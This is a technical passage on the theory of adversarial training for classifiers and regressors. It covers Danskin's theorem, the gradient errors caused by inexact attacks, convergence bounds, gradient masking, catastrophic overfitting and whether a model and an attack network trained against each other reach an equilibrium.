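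Let F(θ, λ) be the loss on one example for weights θ and perturbation λ, and let M(θ) be its maximum over the permitted perturbations. Suppose that these form a closed and bounded set, and that F and its gradient in θ are continuous. The theorem then gives the rate at which M changes as θ moves in a direction v:

the largest value of v · ∇\_θ F(θ, λ) among all worst perturbations λ

If there is only one worst perturbation λ\*, the gradient of M is ∇\_θ F(θ, λ\*). Changing the weights also moves the worst perturbation, but this has no first-order effect on M because λ\* is already the best choice for the attacker.

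Suppose a linear model predicts βx with β = 2, the input is x = 0.8, the target is y = 1, and an attack can shift x by at most δ = 0.1. The worst input is 0.9, where the squared loss is 0.64 and its slope in β is 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. Lowering β to 1.99 should therefore reduce the worst-case loss by about 0.0144, and the actual reduction is 0.0143.

With an inexact attack, the fixed-perturbation gradient is generally not the gradient of A. Ye and colleagues mention that also differentiating through the attack would give a different algorithm. In their example, if the attack moves 40% of the way to the worst point, A is lowest at w = 0, but near that point the fixed-perturbation gradient is about −0.2w. Gradient descent therefore moves away from 0 and settles near w = ±0.35, with a robust loss of 0.061. Training reaches the right weight only if the attack covers at least half the distance.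 The bound from the attack gap does not cover this failure, since it assumes that training minimises A.

Danskin's theorem also applies to the weights of an attack network, provided they stay in a closed and bounded set. If one network is more damaging than every other in its class, the gradient computed with that attack held fixed is the exact gradient of the highest loss the class can cause. A small but fully trained attack network therefore gives the exact gradient of this loss rather than of the loss under the ideal attack. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) extends the theorem to attacks that choose a probability distribution of perturbations for each input, including those that use a network to produce the distribution, but the result still requires the global maximiser.

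### The gradient error of a near-maximiser

If the loss curves downwards strongly enough in the perturbation, a nearly exact attack gives a nearly exact gradient. Suppose that F is strongly concave in λ, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. A perturbation at distance r from the worst one then has a loss at least μr²/2 lower. If its loss falls short by only ε, r is at most √(2ε/μ). Let the number L bound how fast the gradient in the weights changes as the input changes. The error in that gradient is then at most

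L√(2ε/μ)

With L = 10, μ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the error can reach 1. Because of the square root, making the error 10 times smaller requires making the shortfall 100 times smaller.

The loss 10wλ − λ² has exactly these constants. Its worst perturbation is λ = 5w, and its robust loss is 25w². At w = 0.01, the worst perturbation is 0.05 and the true slope in w is 0.5. A perturbation of −0.05 gives a loss only 0.01 below the maximum, but its slope is −0.5, so the update moves w the wrong way. An attack with this shortfall can reverse the direction whenever w is within 0.02 of the optimum. The effect is small here because the robust loss in that range is at most 0.01 above its minimum.

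The average shortfall over the data is the attack gap G, so the average gradient error is at most L√(2G/μ). Random errors partly cancel within a batch, but an attack network's errors tend to be similar on similar inputs, so they may not cancel.

### Measuring how well the search has converged

The shortfall ε is unknown in practice because the true maximum is. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that needs only the gradient g at the perturbed input. For an ℓ∞ budget it is

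c(λ) = δ‖g‖₁ − λ · g

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of g. This is the largest further gain that a linear approximation predicts from any move within the budget. For example, let δ = 0.1 and g = (3, −1). The perturbation (0.1, 0) has c = 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. At (0.1, −0.1), if the gradient is still the same, c is zero and no small permitted move helps.

If the loss is concave in the perturbation, the shortfall is at most c. Under strong concavity, Wang and colleagues bound the gradient error by L√(c/μ). They also tested c on an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, sorting PGD-perturbed test images into 20 groups by c, from 0 to 0.1. As c decreased, accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly.

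Without concavity, however, c = 0 guarantees little, because it also holds at poor local maxima and even at minima, such as a point where a linear regressor predicts the answer exactly.

### How much error remains after long training

Wang and colleagues use the measure in a theorem about optimisation convergence. They assume that the loss has smooth gradients, that it is strongly concave in the perturbation, and that the noise from sampling batches has variance at most σ². After T updates, the average squared length of the robust loss's gradient is at most

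4σ√(BΔ/T) + 2L²c/μ

Here Δ is the initial robust loss minus its minimum, B bounds how fast the gradient of the robust loss changes, and c is the largest value the measure may have after the attack. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. The second term stays the same however long training runs, and it equals 1 when L = 10, μ = 2 and c = 0.01. Even a zero gradient would show only that training had reached a stationary point, which might not be the best robust model.

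Ye and colleagues prove a similar theorem with a floor of 5L²r², where r in their proof is the distance between the attack's perturbation and the worst one. Since r² is at most c/μ, the same numbers give a floor of up to 2.5. Their main text instead defines r as the distance from the original input. With that definition, a better attack would often not lower the floor, because the worst perturbation usually lies at the edge of the budget.

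Cao, Rizk and colleagues (2023), in *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs*, do without concavity. They study a group of computers that train on their own data and repeatedly average their weights with their neighbours' weights. Their remaining error depends on the budget δ:

| Theorem | Assumption about the perturbation | What the theorem bounds | Remaining error from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
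| Wang and colleagues | Loss strongly concave | Squared gradient of the robust loss | 2L²c/μ |
| Ye and colleagues | Loss strongly concave | Squared gradient of the robust loss | 5L²r² |
| Cao and colleagues, loss strongly convex in the weights | Smoothness only | Squared distance from the best weights | Order δ |
| Cao and colleagues, loss not convex in the weights | Smoothness only | Squared gradient of a smoothed robust loss | Order δ² |

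Both of Cao and colleagues' results also include an error proportional to the step size. The δ² term reflects how well a linear approximation works for a small budget. If the gradient with respect to the input changes at a rate of at most K, a one-step attack within a Euclidean distance δ falls short of the ideal attack by at most Kδ². For K = 10, this bound is 0.001 when δ = 0.01. The usual CIFAR-10 box extends up to 1.7 from its centre, and at that distance the bound is about 30, which is too large to be useful.

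### When the loss is not concave

Strong concavity fails for every ReLU model trained with squared error or cross-entropy, because the loss is convex within each linear region. Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing work on distributionally robust optimisation, where a penalty on squared distance can make the attacker's problem concave. A hard budget includes no such penalty.

Without concavity, even an exact attack can give a training direction that raises the robust loss. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the loss is u + 2λv for λ between −1 and 1. The robust loss is then u + 2|v|. At v = 0 every λ gives the same loss, so an attacker may choose λ = 1, which gives the gradient (1, 2). A gradient descent step of size η lowers u by η but moves v to −2η, so the robust loss rises by 3η, however small the step.

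Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the robust loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that the corollary is false when there are several worst perturbations. Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, gives a simpler counterexample, the loss wλ with perturbation λ, whose robust loss |w| rises in both directions from w = 0. Cevher also reports that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses, so near-ties for the worst perturbation appear to be common.

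Latorre and colleagues' remedy uses several perturbations for each update and, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, searches for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the two-weight example, averaging the gradients for λ = 1 and λ = −1 gives (1, 0), and a step in the opposite direction lowers the robust loss. On CIFAR-10, the method made robustness rise faster early in training and was more stable than PGD. But ordinary PGD training worked better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using the statistics of the batch. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain this.

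Near-ties cause the same problem. At v = 0.001 the only worst perturbation is λ = 1, and λ = −1 falls short by 0.004. Yet the gradient at λ = −1 is (1, −2) instead of (1, 2), an error of 4. The error stays at 4 however close v is to zero, so no bound like L√(2ε/μ) can hold here. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, call such a step a "completely wrong search direction" and warn that it can make training cycle. They offer this as a reason to learn the attack, although a learned attack is inexact too. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that a poor perturbation can give a zero gradient, which stops training.

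### Why training usually works anyway

A step that raises the robust loss can still be useful. In the two-weight example, the first step moves v to −2η. The worst perturbation is now λ = −1, with gradient (1, −2), so the second step returns v to 0. After both steps, u and the robust loss have each fallen by 2η.

More generally, let g be the gradient at a perturbation that falls short by ε, and let K bound how fast the gradient in the weights changes as the weights change. The robust loss at any other weights θ′ is at least the loss under that same perturbation, so

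M(θ′) ≥ M(θ) − ε + g · (θ′ − θ) − (K/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

Any nearby weights whose robust loss is lower by clearly more than ε must therefore lie on the side that −g points to. A single update may overshoot, but it moves in broadly the right direction. Cao and colleagues base their non-convex theorem on weak convexity, a closely related property. The inequality also limits the damage from near-ties. In the example, an attack that never falls short by more than 0.004 can choose the wrong side only while v is within 0.001 of zero.

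This fits with experience. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem "does not strictly apply" to PGD training, but finds that the training works well in practice, at least against the kind of attack used during training.

### How strong the attack must be, and when

Ye and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network against PGD attacks of different lengths. They tested it with 20-step PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares class scores instead of using the cross-entropy:

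| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under 20-step PGD | Under Carlini–Wagner | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-step PGD | 90.16% | 31.70% | 13.36% | 6,913 |
| 10-step PGD | 85.27% | 47.31% | 51.73% | 23,108 |
| PGD rising from 2 to 10 steps | 85.52% | 47.62% | 52.94% | 14,309 |

Training with two steps instead of ten lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points under PGD and by 38 under Carlini–Wagner, so testing with an attack similar to the one used in training can greatly understate the loss of robustness. On MNIST, training with 10, 20 and 40 steps gave robust accuracies of 68%, 85% and 91%. Ye and colleagues list a step size of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 for MNIST, so ten steps can move a pixel by at most 0.1 from its starting point.

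The third row shows that the attack can be weak at first. Wang and colleagues had already found that using FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes over the data, and PGD afterwards, made the final model more robust than using PGD throughout. They then developed a method that stops PGD on each image once c falls below a threshold, and lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0 as training proceeds. With this method, a large CIFAR-10 network had 48.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% after ordinary PGD training. The gain was only half a percentage point under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

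That gain in robustness may not be reliable. When Ye and colleagues ran Wang and colleagues' method, it matched ten-step PGD training under the PGD test (47.75%) but did worse under Carlini–Wagner (47.70%, against 51.73% for PGD training). There is stronger evidence that weak early attacks save time without doing harm.

Ye and colleagues' plots of the loss around an MNIST image suggest why. After one pass over the data, the surface was smooth, and 2-step and 40-step attacks reached similar losses. By the eighth pass, the surface was much steeper, and the 2-step attack reached a much lower loss than the 40-step attack. A fixed attack's gap therefore grew during training, so an attack network that is good enough at the start may need to improve to remain good enough.

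### An exact attack on the wrong loss

An attack can have no gap in cross-entropy and still miss errors. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. The classifier is right, with a loss of 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45, a second class 0.50 and the third 0.05. The classifier is now wrong, but its loss is only 0.80, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation.

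Cevher recommends running a separate search for each wrong class to raise that class's score relative to the correct one, then keeping the most successful result. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image. In Cevher's experiments on CIFAR-10, the model trained with ordinary PGD lost robustness late in training, but a model trained this way did not.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when damaging perturbations exist but a model's gradients don't lead an attacker to them. Multiplying a classifier's scores by a large number can cause it. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a score of 0.3, and someone multiplies all its scores by 100. No decision changes, so the model is as easy to fool as before. But with a score of 30, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Software that computes the gradient from this probability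 minus 1 then returns zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD moves the input. An attack network would learn nothing from such a model either, because it trains on the same gradients. Dividing the scores by 100 before the attack exposes the weakness.

Attacks that don't use the model's own gradients can reveal gradient masking. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network with ordinary PGD. It correctly classified 40% of images under a 20-step PGD attack on the network itself, and 66% when the perturbations were made on a different network. The direct attack normally does more harm, as it did here. If the transferred perturbations had done more, the network's own gradients would have been misleading.

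### Catastrophic overfitting

In catastrophic overfitting, training itself produces a model that defeats a one-step attack. A small example shows how this pays. Take an input of 0, a budget of 1, a weight w between 0 and 1, and the loss

1 + w · sin(3πλ/2)

When w is positive, the slope at λ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to λ = 1, where the loss is 1 − w. Training against FGSM therefore raises w to 1, which lowers the loss under FGSM from 1 to 0. But the loss at λ = 1/3 is 1 + w, so the robust loss rises from 1 to 2. The robust loss is lowest at w = 0, where it equals the loss under FGSM.

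A random starting point makes this incentive much weaker but doesn't remove it. If the attack starts at a uniformly random point between −1 and 1, takes a step of size 1 and clips the result, its average loss is about 1 − 0.15w, which still falls as w rises.

This fits the experiments by Wong and colleagues, in which a random start prevented the collapse only when the step was not too long. They also found that the collapse happens within a few passes over the data, and that running PGD on a small batch of training images detects it early enough to stop training.

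The usual explanation is that the loss curves sharply within the budget, so the gradient at the start is a poor guide to the loss a full step away. On such a model, the steps of a multi-step attack keep changing direction and partly cancel, so the final perturbation is shorter than the budget allows. In experiments, this shortening correlates closely with the collapse, and one training method uses it to decide when to add attack steps. Researchers working on faster training are still testing for the problem in 2026.

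An attack network can fail in the same way. If it outputs λ = 1 in the sine example, the slope of the loss is zero, so gradient training can't improve the network. Wang and colleagues' measure is also zero, although λ = 1 is the least harmful perturbation available. A PGD attack from several random starts would find the loss's peak at λ = 1/3.

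## Does training two networks against each other settle down?

The attack network and the model it attacks learn at the same time, so neither has a fixed target. Haldar and Song assume that this process ends near a solution when they derive their convergence rate. Their algorithm searches for an equilibrium, which may not exist, and gradient training can also stop at a point that is not an equilibrium and where the model is not robust.

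### The alternating algorithm

Algorithm 1 in Haldar and Song's paper works as follows:

1. Draw the initial weights of both networks at random, between −1/√k and 1/√k for a layer that receives k inputs.
2. Hold the attack network fixed and take P gradient steps on the model's weights, to lower the total loss on the perturbed training examples.
3. Hold the model fixed and take H gradient steps on the attack network's weights, to raise the same total.
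4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.

The experiments use P = H = 1, with T = 100 for classification and T = 400 for regression. They train both networks with Adam, which adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The learning rate is 0.001 for the model and 0.0002 for the attack network, so the attack network's weights move about a fifth as fast.

A large H would give the model a nearly fully trained attack at every update but would require more computation. A large P would let the model adapt to an attack that is no longer tuned to it.

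### From the best robust model to an equilibrium

Theorem 4.1 assumes conditions (19) and (20), which call for a separately trained attack on every candidate model. In practice, Haldar and Song replace them with a pair that involves only one model f̂ and one attack λ̂:

(21) R_n(f̂, λ̂) ≥ sup over λ in Λ_n of R_n(f̂, λ) − η

(22) R_n(f̂, λ̂) ≤ inf over f in C_n of R_n(f, λ̂) + η̃

Here R_n is again the average loss on the sample, and η and η̃ are small tolerances. Condition (21) requires the attack to be nearly the best against f̂. Condition (22) requires f̂ to be nearly the best model against λ̂, so the other models are evaluated under an attack trained against f̂, not themselves. Together, the conditions describe an approximate equilibrium. *Randomization matters* defines the exact version, a pure Nash equilibrium, in which the classifier and the attack are each a best response to the other.

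Haldar and Song call the two pairs of conditions equivalent, because training is a zero-sum game in which one side's loss is the other's gain. But this holds in only one direction. Let the min-max value be the lowest loss the model can secure when the attacker moves second, and the max-min value the highest loss the attacker can secure when the model moves second. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so max-min is at most min-max. Conditions (21) and (22) give

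min-max ≤ sup over λ of R_n(f̂, λ) ≤ R_n(f̂, λ̂) + η ≤ inf over f of R_n(f, λ̂) + η + η̃ ≤ max-min + η + η̃

If the algorithm reaches an approximate equilibrium, the worst-case loss of f̂ on the sample is within η + η̃ of the best possible, and Theorem 4.1 can apply to f̂. But an approximate equilibrium can exist only if the min-max and max-min values differ by at most η + η̃. Theorem 4.1 needs tolerances that shrink to zero as the sample grows, so the gap between these two values must shrink to zero too.

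### A game with no equilibrium

Take a regressor that predicts θ − x, with one trainable weight θ, and a single training example with x = 0 and y = 0. With a budget of 1, the loss is

(θ − λ)², for λ between −1 and 1

The attacker's best reply is the end of the interval farther from θ, which gives a robust loss of (|θ| + 1)². This loss is lowest at θ = 0, so the min-max value is 1. If the attacker moves first, the model can set θ = λ and the loss is 0, so the max-min value is 0. The two values differ by 1, and no pair (θ, λ) satisfies (21) and (22) with tolerances that add up to less than 1.

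The result of training depends on how each side moves. These are four ways of training, with θ = 0.5 and λ = −0.5 at the start:

| Training method | Final θ | Loss under the current attack | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side plays its best reply in turn | Jumps between −1 and 1 | Alternates between 4 and 0 | 4 |
| Gradient steps, rates 0.1 (model) and 0.02 (attack) | −0.69 | 0 | 2.86 |
| Gradient steps, rates 0.02 (model) and 0.1 (attack) | −1 | 0 | 4 |
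| Gradient steps of rate 0.01 for the model, best reply for the attack | Within 0.02 of 0 | 1 to 1.04 | 1 to 1.04 |

The second row uses the same ratio of learning rates as Haldar and Song. Training settles completely and the training loss falls to zero, but the model ends up less robust than at the start, when its robust loss was 2.25. The attack has stopped at its least harmful point, where its gradient is zero. A faster attack does no better here, because it moves to −1 and stays there while the model moves towards it. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence of an equilibrium. A better check is to freeze the model and train several new attacks against it from different starting points.

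The method in the last row nearly solves the original problem, although no equilibrium exists. It needs an attack that can switch sides as soon as the other side becomes more harmful, which PGD can do if it tries several random starts.

An attacker who picks λ = 1 or λ = −1 with equal probability restores the equilibrium. The expected loss is then θ² + 1, so the model's best choice is θ = 0, where both perturbations are equally harmful. Random noise doesn't help an attack network against a fixed model, but here it keeps the model from adapting to one perturbation.

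The attack networks in Haldar and Song's experiments have no random input. With many similar training examples, a deterministic attack could have the same effect as a random one by pushing half of them up and half down. But such an attack jumps back and forth between neighbouring inputs, and these jumps make it hard to approximate.

### Equilibria in adversarial classification

When the loss counts errors, the classifier may need to randomise as well. Suppose an attacker can move an input to point A or point B, and the defender has two classifiers, one wrong only at A and the other wrong only at B. The attacker can always fool either classifier used alone. If the defender picks one at random after the attacker has chosen a point, the error rate is 50%. An attacker who picks a point at random can guarantee the same rate whichever classifier the defender uses.

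Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, show that both sides need to randomise in general. They prove that min-max and max-min are equal when both do, so approximate equilibria always exist. They also give algorithms that train a mixture of classifiers to approximate this common value. Their result supports the exchange of min and max that Haldar and Song need, but for a game between random mixtures, whereas Algorithm 1 trains one model and one deterministic attack.

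If the loss is convex in the model's output, as squared error is, averaging the outputs of two models does at least as well as choosing between the models at random. The model therefore need not randomise if the average of any two permitted models is also permitted. Networks of a fixed size generally don't meet this condition, because representing the average of two of them can take a network twice as wide.

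Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) applies this to a game between an attacker and a defender with a finite list of classifiers, and notes that linear programming can solve zero-sum games in polynomial time. A game between networks with 32-bit weights is also finite. However, an attack network with 17,000 weights, about the size of Haldar and Song's, has 2^544,000 possible settings, and the linear program would need a variable for each.

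Even when a deterministic equilibrium exists, alternating training can fail to reach it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) shows this for linear classifiers on data with symmetric features. If some features are non-robust, alternating best responses may never converge, even though every equilibrium has the same classifier.

One feature is enough to show how this can happen. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let the feature be 0.1y, and let the attacker change it by at most 0.3. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker subtracts 0.3y, which leaves −0.2y. The classifier's best weight is then negative. In response, the attacker instead adds 0.3y to the original feature, which gives 0.4y, and the best weight is positive again. At the equilibrium, the weight is zero and the attacker subtracts exactly 0.1y, which removes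 all information from the feature. But when the weight is zero, no attack changes the classifier's output, so nothing leads the attacker to choose this one.

The same paper avoids the cycle by writing the worst perturbation as a formula in the weights and minimising the resulting robust loss directly. This works for linear models because the formula is known, but an attack network is meant for models that have no such formula.

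### Gradient steps that go round in circles

Full best responses are an extreme case, and small gradient steps might be expected to behave better. For the loss θλ, the only equilibrium is at θ = λ = 0. If both sides take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time,

θ ← θ − 0.1λ and λ ← λ + 0.1θ

Each round of this method, called simultaneous gradient descent-ascent, multiplies θ² + λ² by 1.01. After 100 rounds, the distance from the equilibrium has grown by a factor of 1.01^50, or about 1.64.

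Algorithm 1 alternates the updates instead, so the attacker's update uses the new θ. The quantity θ² + λ² − 0.1θλ then stays exactly constant. The pair (θ, λ) circles the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds, at a distance that varies by only about 5%. Alternation prevents the growth but does not produce convergence, and giving the two sides different small learning rates only changes the shape of the orbit.

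The average of θ over the rounds does converge. Each attack step adds 0.1θ to λ, so the average of θ over T rounds is the total change in λ divided by 0.1T. Since λ stays bounded, this average shrinks in proportion to 1/T. For neural networks, averaging weights is less reliable, because averaging two good sets of weights can produce a poor network.

Different learning rates can make the difference between convergence and divergence when the loss curves downwards in the perturbation. Consider

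−θ²/2 + 2θλ − λ²/2

The worst perturbation is λ = 2θ, if the budget allows it, so the robust loss is 1.5θ² and the best model is θ = 0. With learning rates of 0.1 for the model and 0.02 for the attack, alternating steps spiral away from zero, growing by about 3.8% a round on average. With the rates swapped, they spiral towards zero, shrinking by about 4.2% a round on average. A fast attack stays close to the worst perturbation, so by Danskin's theorem each model step approximately follows the gradient of the robust loss.

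The point θ = λ = 0 is not an equilibrium here, because if λ stayed at zero, the model could lower its loss by moving θ in either direction. Training with a fast attack therefore reaches the best robust model at a point that fails condition (22). This suggests that training for robustness should aim to keep the attack adapted to the current model rather than to reach an equilibrium.

In Haldar and Song's experiments, the attack has the lower learning rate. This does not prove that the attack lags, because how far a perturbation moves depends on the attack network's structure as well as its weights. But the theory of two-speed updates supports giving the attack the higher rate, or using a larger H. The theory also assumes that the loss curves downwards in the attacker's variables. This assumption fails for ReLU models with the usual losses, and it is even less likely to hold when the variables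 are the weights of an attack network.

No efficient algorithm can find an equilibrium for every pair of networks unless P = NP. When the attack budget is zero, the game reduces to ordinary training, and finding the best weights is NP-hard even for very small networks. Proofs of optimisation convergence therefore restrict the model, the data or the attack.

### Guarantees relative to the attack in use

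One group of proofs allows almost any attack, and promises correspondingly little. The idea comes from online learning, in which a learner faces a sequence of losses that an opponent may choose. Let L_t be the average loss on the perturbed examples of round t, and suppose for now that it is convex in the weights W. Let W\* be the best robust weights, D their distance from the initial weights, G a bound on the length of the gradient, and a the step size. After T rounds of gradient descent,

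average of L_t(W_t) ≤ average of L_t(W\*) + D²/(2aT) + aG²/2

No attack can raise the loss at W\* above its robust loss. The average training loss therefore exceeds the best robust loss by at most the last two terms. For D = G = 1, T = 10,000 and a = 0.01, those terms add up to 0.01.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, prove a bound of this kind for deep ReLU networks. A very wide network is almost linear in its weights near their random starting values, so a convex loss is almost convex in the weights there. They show that this holds for all inputs of length 1, so it holds wherever the attack moves an example. Their algorithm trains only the hidden layers and, after each step, projects the weights back to a small region around their starting values.

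To reach an accuracy of ε, Gao and colleagues need a width of order R⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, where H is now the number of layers and R sets the size of the region. Halving ε multiplies this width by 128, and doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 65,536. With this width, the loss under the attack at the best round is within ε of the lowest robust loss in the region.

The theorem even allows an attack that leaves every input unchanged, and then it guarantees only that ordinary training fits the data. The guarantee can hold when the model is not robust. In the second row of the table above, the training loss is 0, below the best robust loss of 1, but the model's actual robust loss is 2.86. To bound the true robust loss at a given round, one has to add that round's attack gap to the training loss.

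Gao and colleagues define the attack as a fixed function of the current weights and the input, whereas an attack network also depends on its earlier updates. The inequality above doesn't depend on how the perturbations were produced, so the result should extend to an attack network that trains alongside the model. It would still not show whether the attack network learns anything.

The matching condition on the attacker is that the average loss it causes over the rounds comes within ε of what the best single attack could have achieved against the same sequence of models. If this condition held, a model chosen at random from the sequence would be nearly as robust as possible against any fixed attack in the class. Gradient steps on an attack network are not guaranteed to meet it, because the loss is not concave in the network's weights.

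The required width has fallen since 2019. Gao and colleagues also prove that a robust network exists near the starting point, but both the region needed and the width can be exponentially large in the input dimension. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, by Mianjy and Arora, reports that a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues reduced both the width and the computation to polynomial size for ReLU networks. But the 2020 result requires strongly separated training data, and its guarantee also covers only the attack used in training.

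### Proofs that need a good attack

Mianjy and Arora prove that the attack works too, for a network with one hidden layer of any width. The units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero. The data must be linearly separable with a margin γ larger than the budget δ, so a linear model could already solve the problem.

One half of their proof shows that training makes the network perform well under whatever attack is in use, as long as the attack respects the budget. This half should carry over to a changing attack network. The other half shows that if some perturbation fools the network by a sufficient margin, PGD finds one that is nearly as effective. That result relies on the steps PGD takes for each input, and it has no counterpart for an attack network.

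For a linear model, the number of training updates sufficient for a robust error of at most 2ε is

128(B + δ)² / ((γ − δ)²ε²)

where B bounds the length of the inputs. With B = 1, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and a target error of 10%, this is about 6.2 million updates. Raising the budget to 0.15 increases it to about 27 million, and the bound becomes infinite as the budget approaches the margin.

*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (Li and Telgarsky, 2023) drops the requirement that the data be separable. It proves that if a ReLU network with one hidden layer is trained with early stopping, so that the weights stay near their starting point, the robust loss on new data can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. This is closer to what a user wants than a guarantee about training examples. But the proof assumes an oracle that returns the worst perturbation for every training input at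 every step. An attack network could replace the oracle only if the gap between its attacks and the worst case stayed small throughout training. Neither the approximation theorem nor Theorem 4.1 shows that gradient training keeps this gap small.

### Large steps and exact learning curves

Two papers from 2026 study adversarial training with an exact attack, so any difficulties they find would remain even with a perfect attack network. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) analyses logistic regression under an ℓ∞ budget of δ. The worst perturbation lowers the score of the correct class by δ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the robust loss can be written as a formula.

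If a linear classifier can separate the data even after the attack, gradient descent with any constant step size converges in direction to the classifier with the largest robust margin. Earlier work required step sizes exponentially small in the dimension. Convergence is slow, with an error in direction of order ln ln t / ln t after t steps. With a constant factor of 1, the error is still 0.19 after a million steps.

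The loss behaves worse in adversarial training than in ordinary training. In ordinary logistic regression, the loss may rise and fall at first but eventually decreases at every step, and a well-chosen large step size can bring it down to about 1/T² after T steps. For any T, Feng and Paudice construct a data set on which the loss in adversarial training is still above a positive constant after T steps, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises at infinitely many steps.

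The data set contains a single example with one strong coordinate, equal to 2, and many coordinates weaker than the budget. The weak coordinates behave like the non-robust feature in the earlier cycle. The best weight for each is zero, but each gradient step overshoots it, and the small errors add up to a large loss. The construction rules out a uniform guarantee, but it uses 1.6 billion weak coordinates for T = 100, so it doesn't show what happens on ordinary data. On any one separable data set, the loss still falls roughly as 1/t.

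A trained attack network adds a further delay. Whenever a weight crosses zero, the worst perturbation of the corresponding input coordinate changes sign. Until the attack network adapts, it pushes that coordinate in the direction that helps the model. The theorems of Feng and Paudice do not cover this case.

They also measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, while training four types of network on CIFAR-10. In ordinary training with step size s, sharpness typically rises to about 2/s, the limit for stable gradient descent, and stays near it. In adversarial training it rose and then drifted downwards. Small random perturbations did not have this effect, so the decline seems to come from the attack's response to the model and not just from changing inputs. The adversarial perturbations came from direct attacks such as FGSM, and results with a slowly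 learning attack network might fall anywhere between the ordinary and adversarial patterns.

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) computes whole learning curves for linear and logistic regression and similar models. The inputs come from one or two Gaussian distributions, and each update uses a new example. As the number of coordinates grows, the random course of training approaches the solution of a system of differential equations, which predicts the robust loss at every stage.

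Least squares shows what the attack does to the updates. Let r be the prediction error on an example and W the weight vector. Under an ℓ2 budget, the worst perturbation raises the error from |r| to |r| + δ‖W‖. Half the squared error then has the gradient

r(1 + δ‖W‖/|r|) · x + (δ|r|/‖W‖ + δ²) · W

The first term is the ordinary gradient with a larger learning rate. The second pulls the weights towards zero, like the penalty on large weights in ridge regression. The strengths of both terms change during training, and Sabelli shows that, if training converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem.

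Sabelli also proves that, with one Gaussian class, no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best robust weights. Ordinary least squares without noise does have such a rate, because every example's gradient is zero at the solution. Under attack, individual examples still have nonzero gradients at the best robust weights, so a constant rate keeps moving the weights. Training against a network that computed the ideal attack exactly would have the same problem. If the network only approximated the ideal attack, the equations would also need to track that network's weights, which they currently leave out.

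### Should both networks share one loss?

In all these results, the model and the attacker use the same loss, or nearly the same one. Robey, Cevher and their co-authors argue that this zero-sum game is the wrong formulation for classification. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error. Lowering the bound limits the error, but raising it does not guarantee a misclassification, which is why the exact attack in the earlier three-class example failed to find one that existed. In their formulation, the attacker raises a wrong class's score relative to the correct one, while the model still minimises cross-entropy.

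Mianjy and Arora make a similar diagnosis and have the attacker maximise a lower bound on the error instead. In a two-class problem, let z be the score in favour of the correct class. The usual cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), and their attacker maximises −ln(1 + e^z). Both rise as z falls, so an exact attacker would choose the same perturbation for either. But at z = 10, where the model is confidently correct, the slope of cross-entropy is about −0.00005 and that of the replacement is almost −1, so an attacker that takes gradient steps gets a much stronger signal from the replacement.

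The objection has good replies. If the attack is exact, a low robust cross-entropy guarantees a low robust error. Li and Telgarsky show that when the robust loss can't be made low, a two-class model with nearly the best robust loss still has nearly the lowest robust error, provided the user chooses the right cut-off between the classes. In the earlier example with scores of 0.01 and −0.01, a cut-off of 0 gave a robust error of 100%, but a cut-off of 0.02 assigns every input to the same class and gives 50%, the best possible. Mianjy and Arora also found that their replacement loss made little difference to test performance.

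These replies weaken the objection most when there are two classes or the attack is exact. Neither condition holds for an attack network on a problem with many classes. Step 3 of Algorithm 1 can easily be changed to raise the score of a wrong class while step 2 still lowers cross-entropy. The two sides then have different objectives, so the min-max argument behind (21) and (22) no longer applies directly. Some games of this kind still behave like zero-sum games. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, the attacker's payoff differs from the defender's loss only by an amount that the attacker can't influence, so the attacker's best replies are the same as in a zero-sum game and the defender expects the same loss at every equilibrium. The score-based objective does not have this form in general.

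## Which attack networks have been built, and how robust were the models trained against them?

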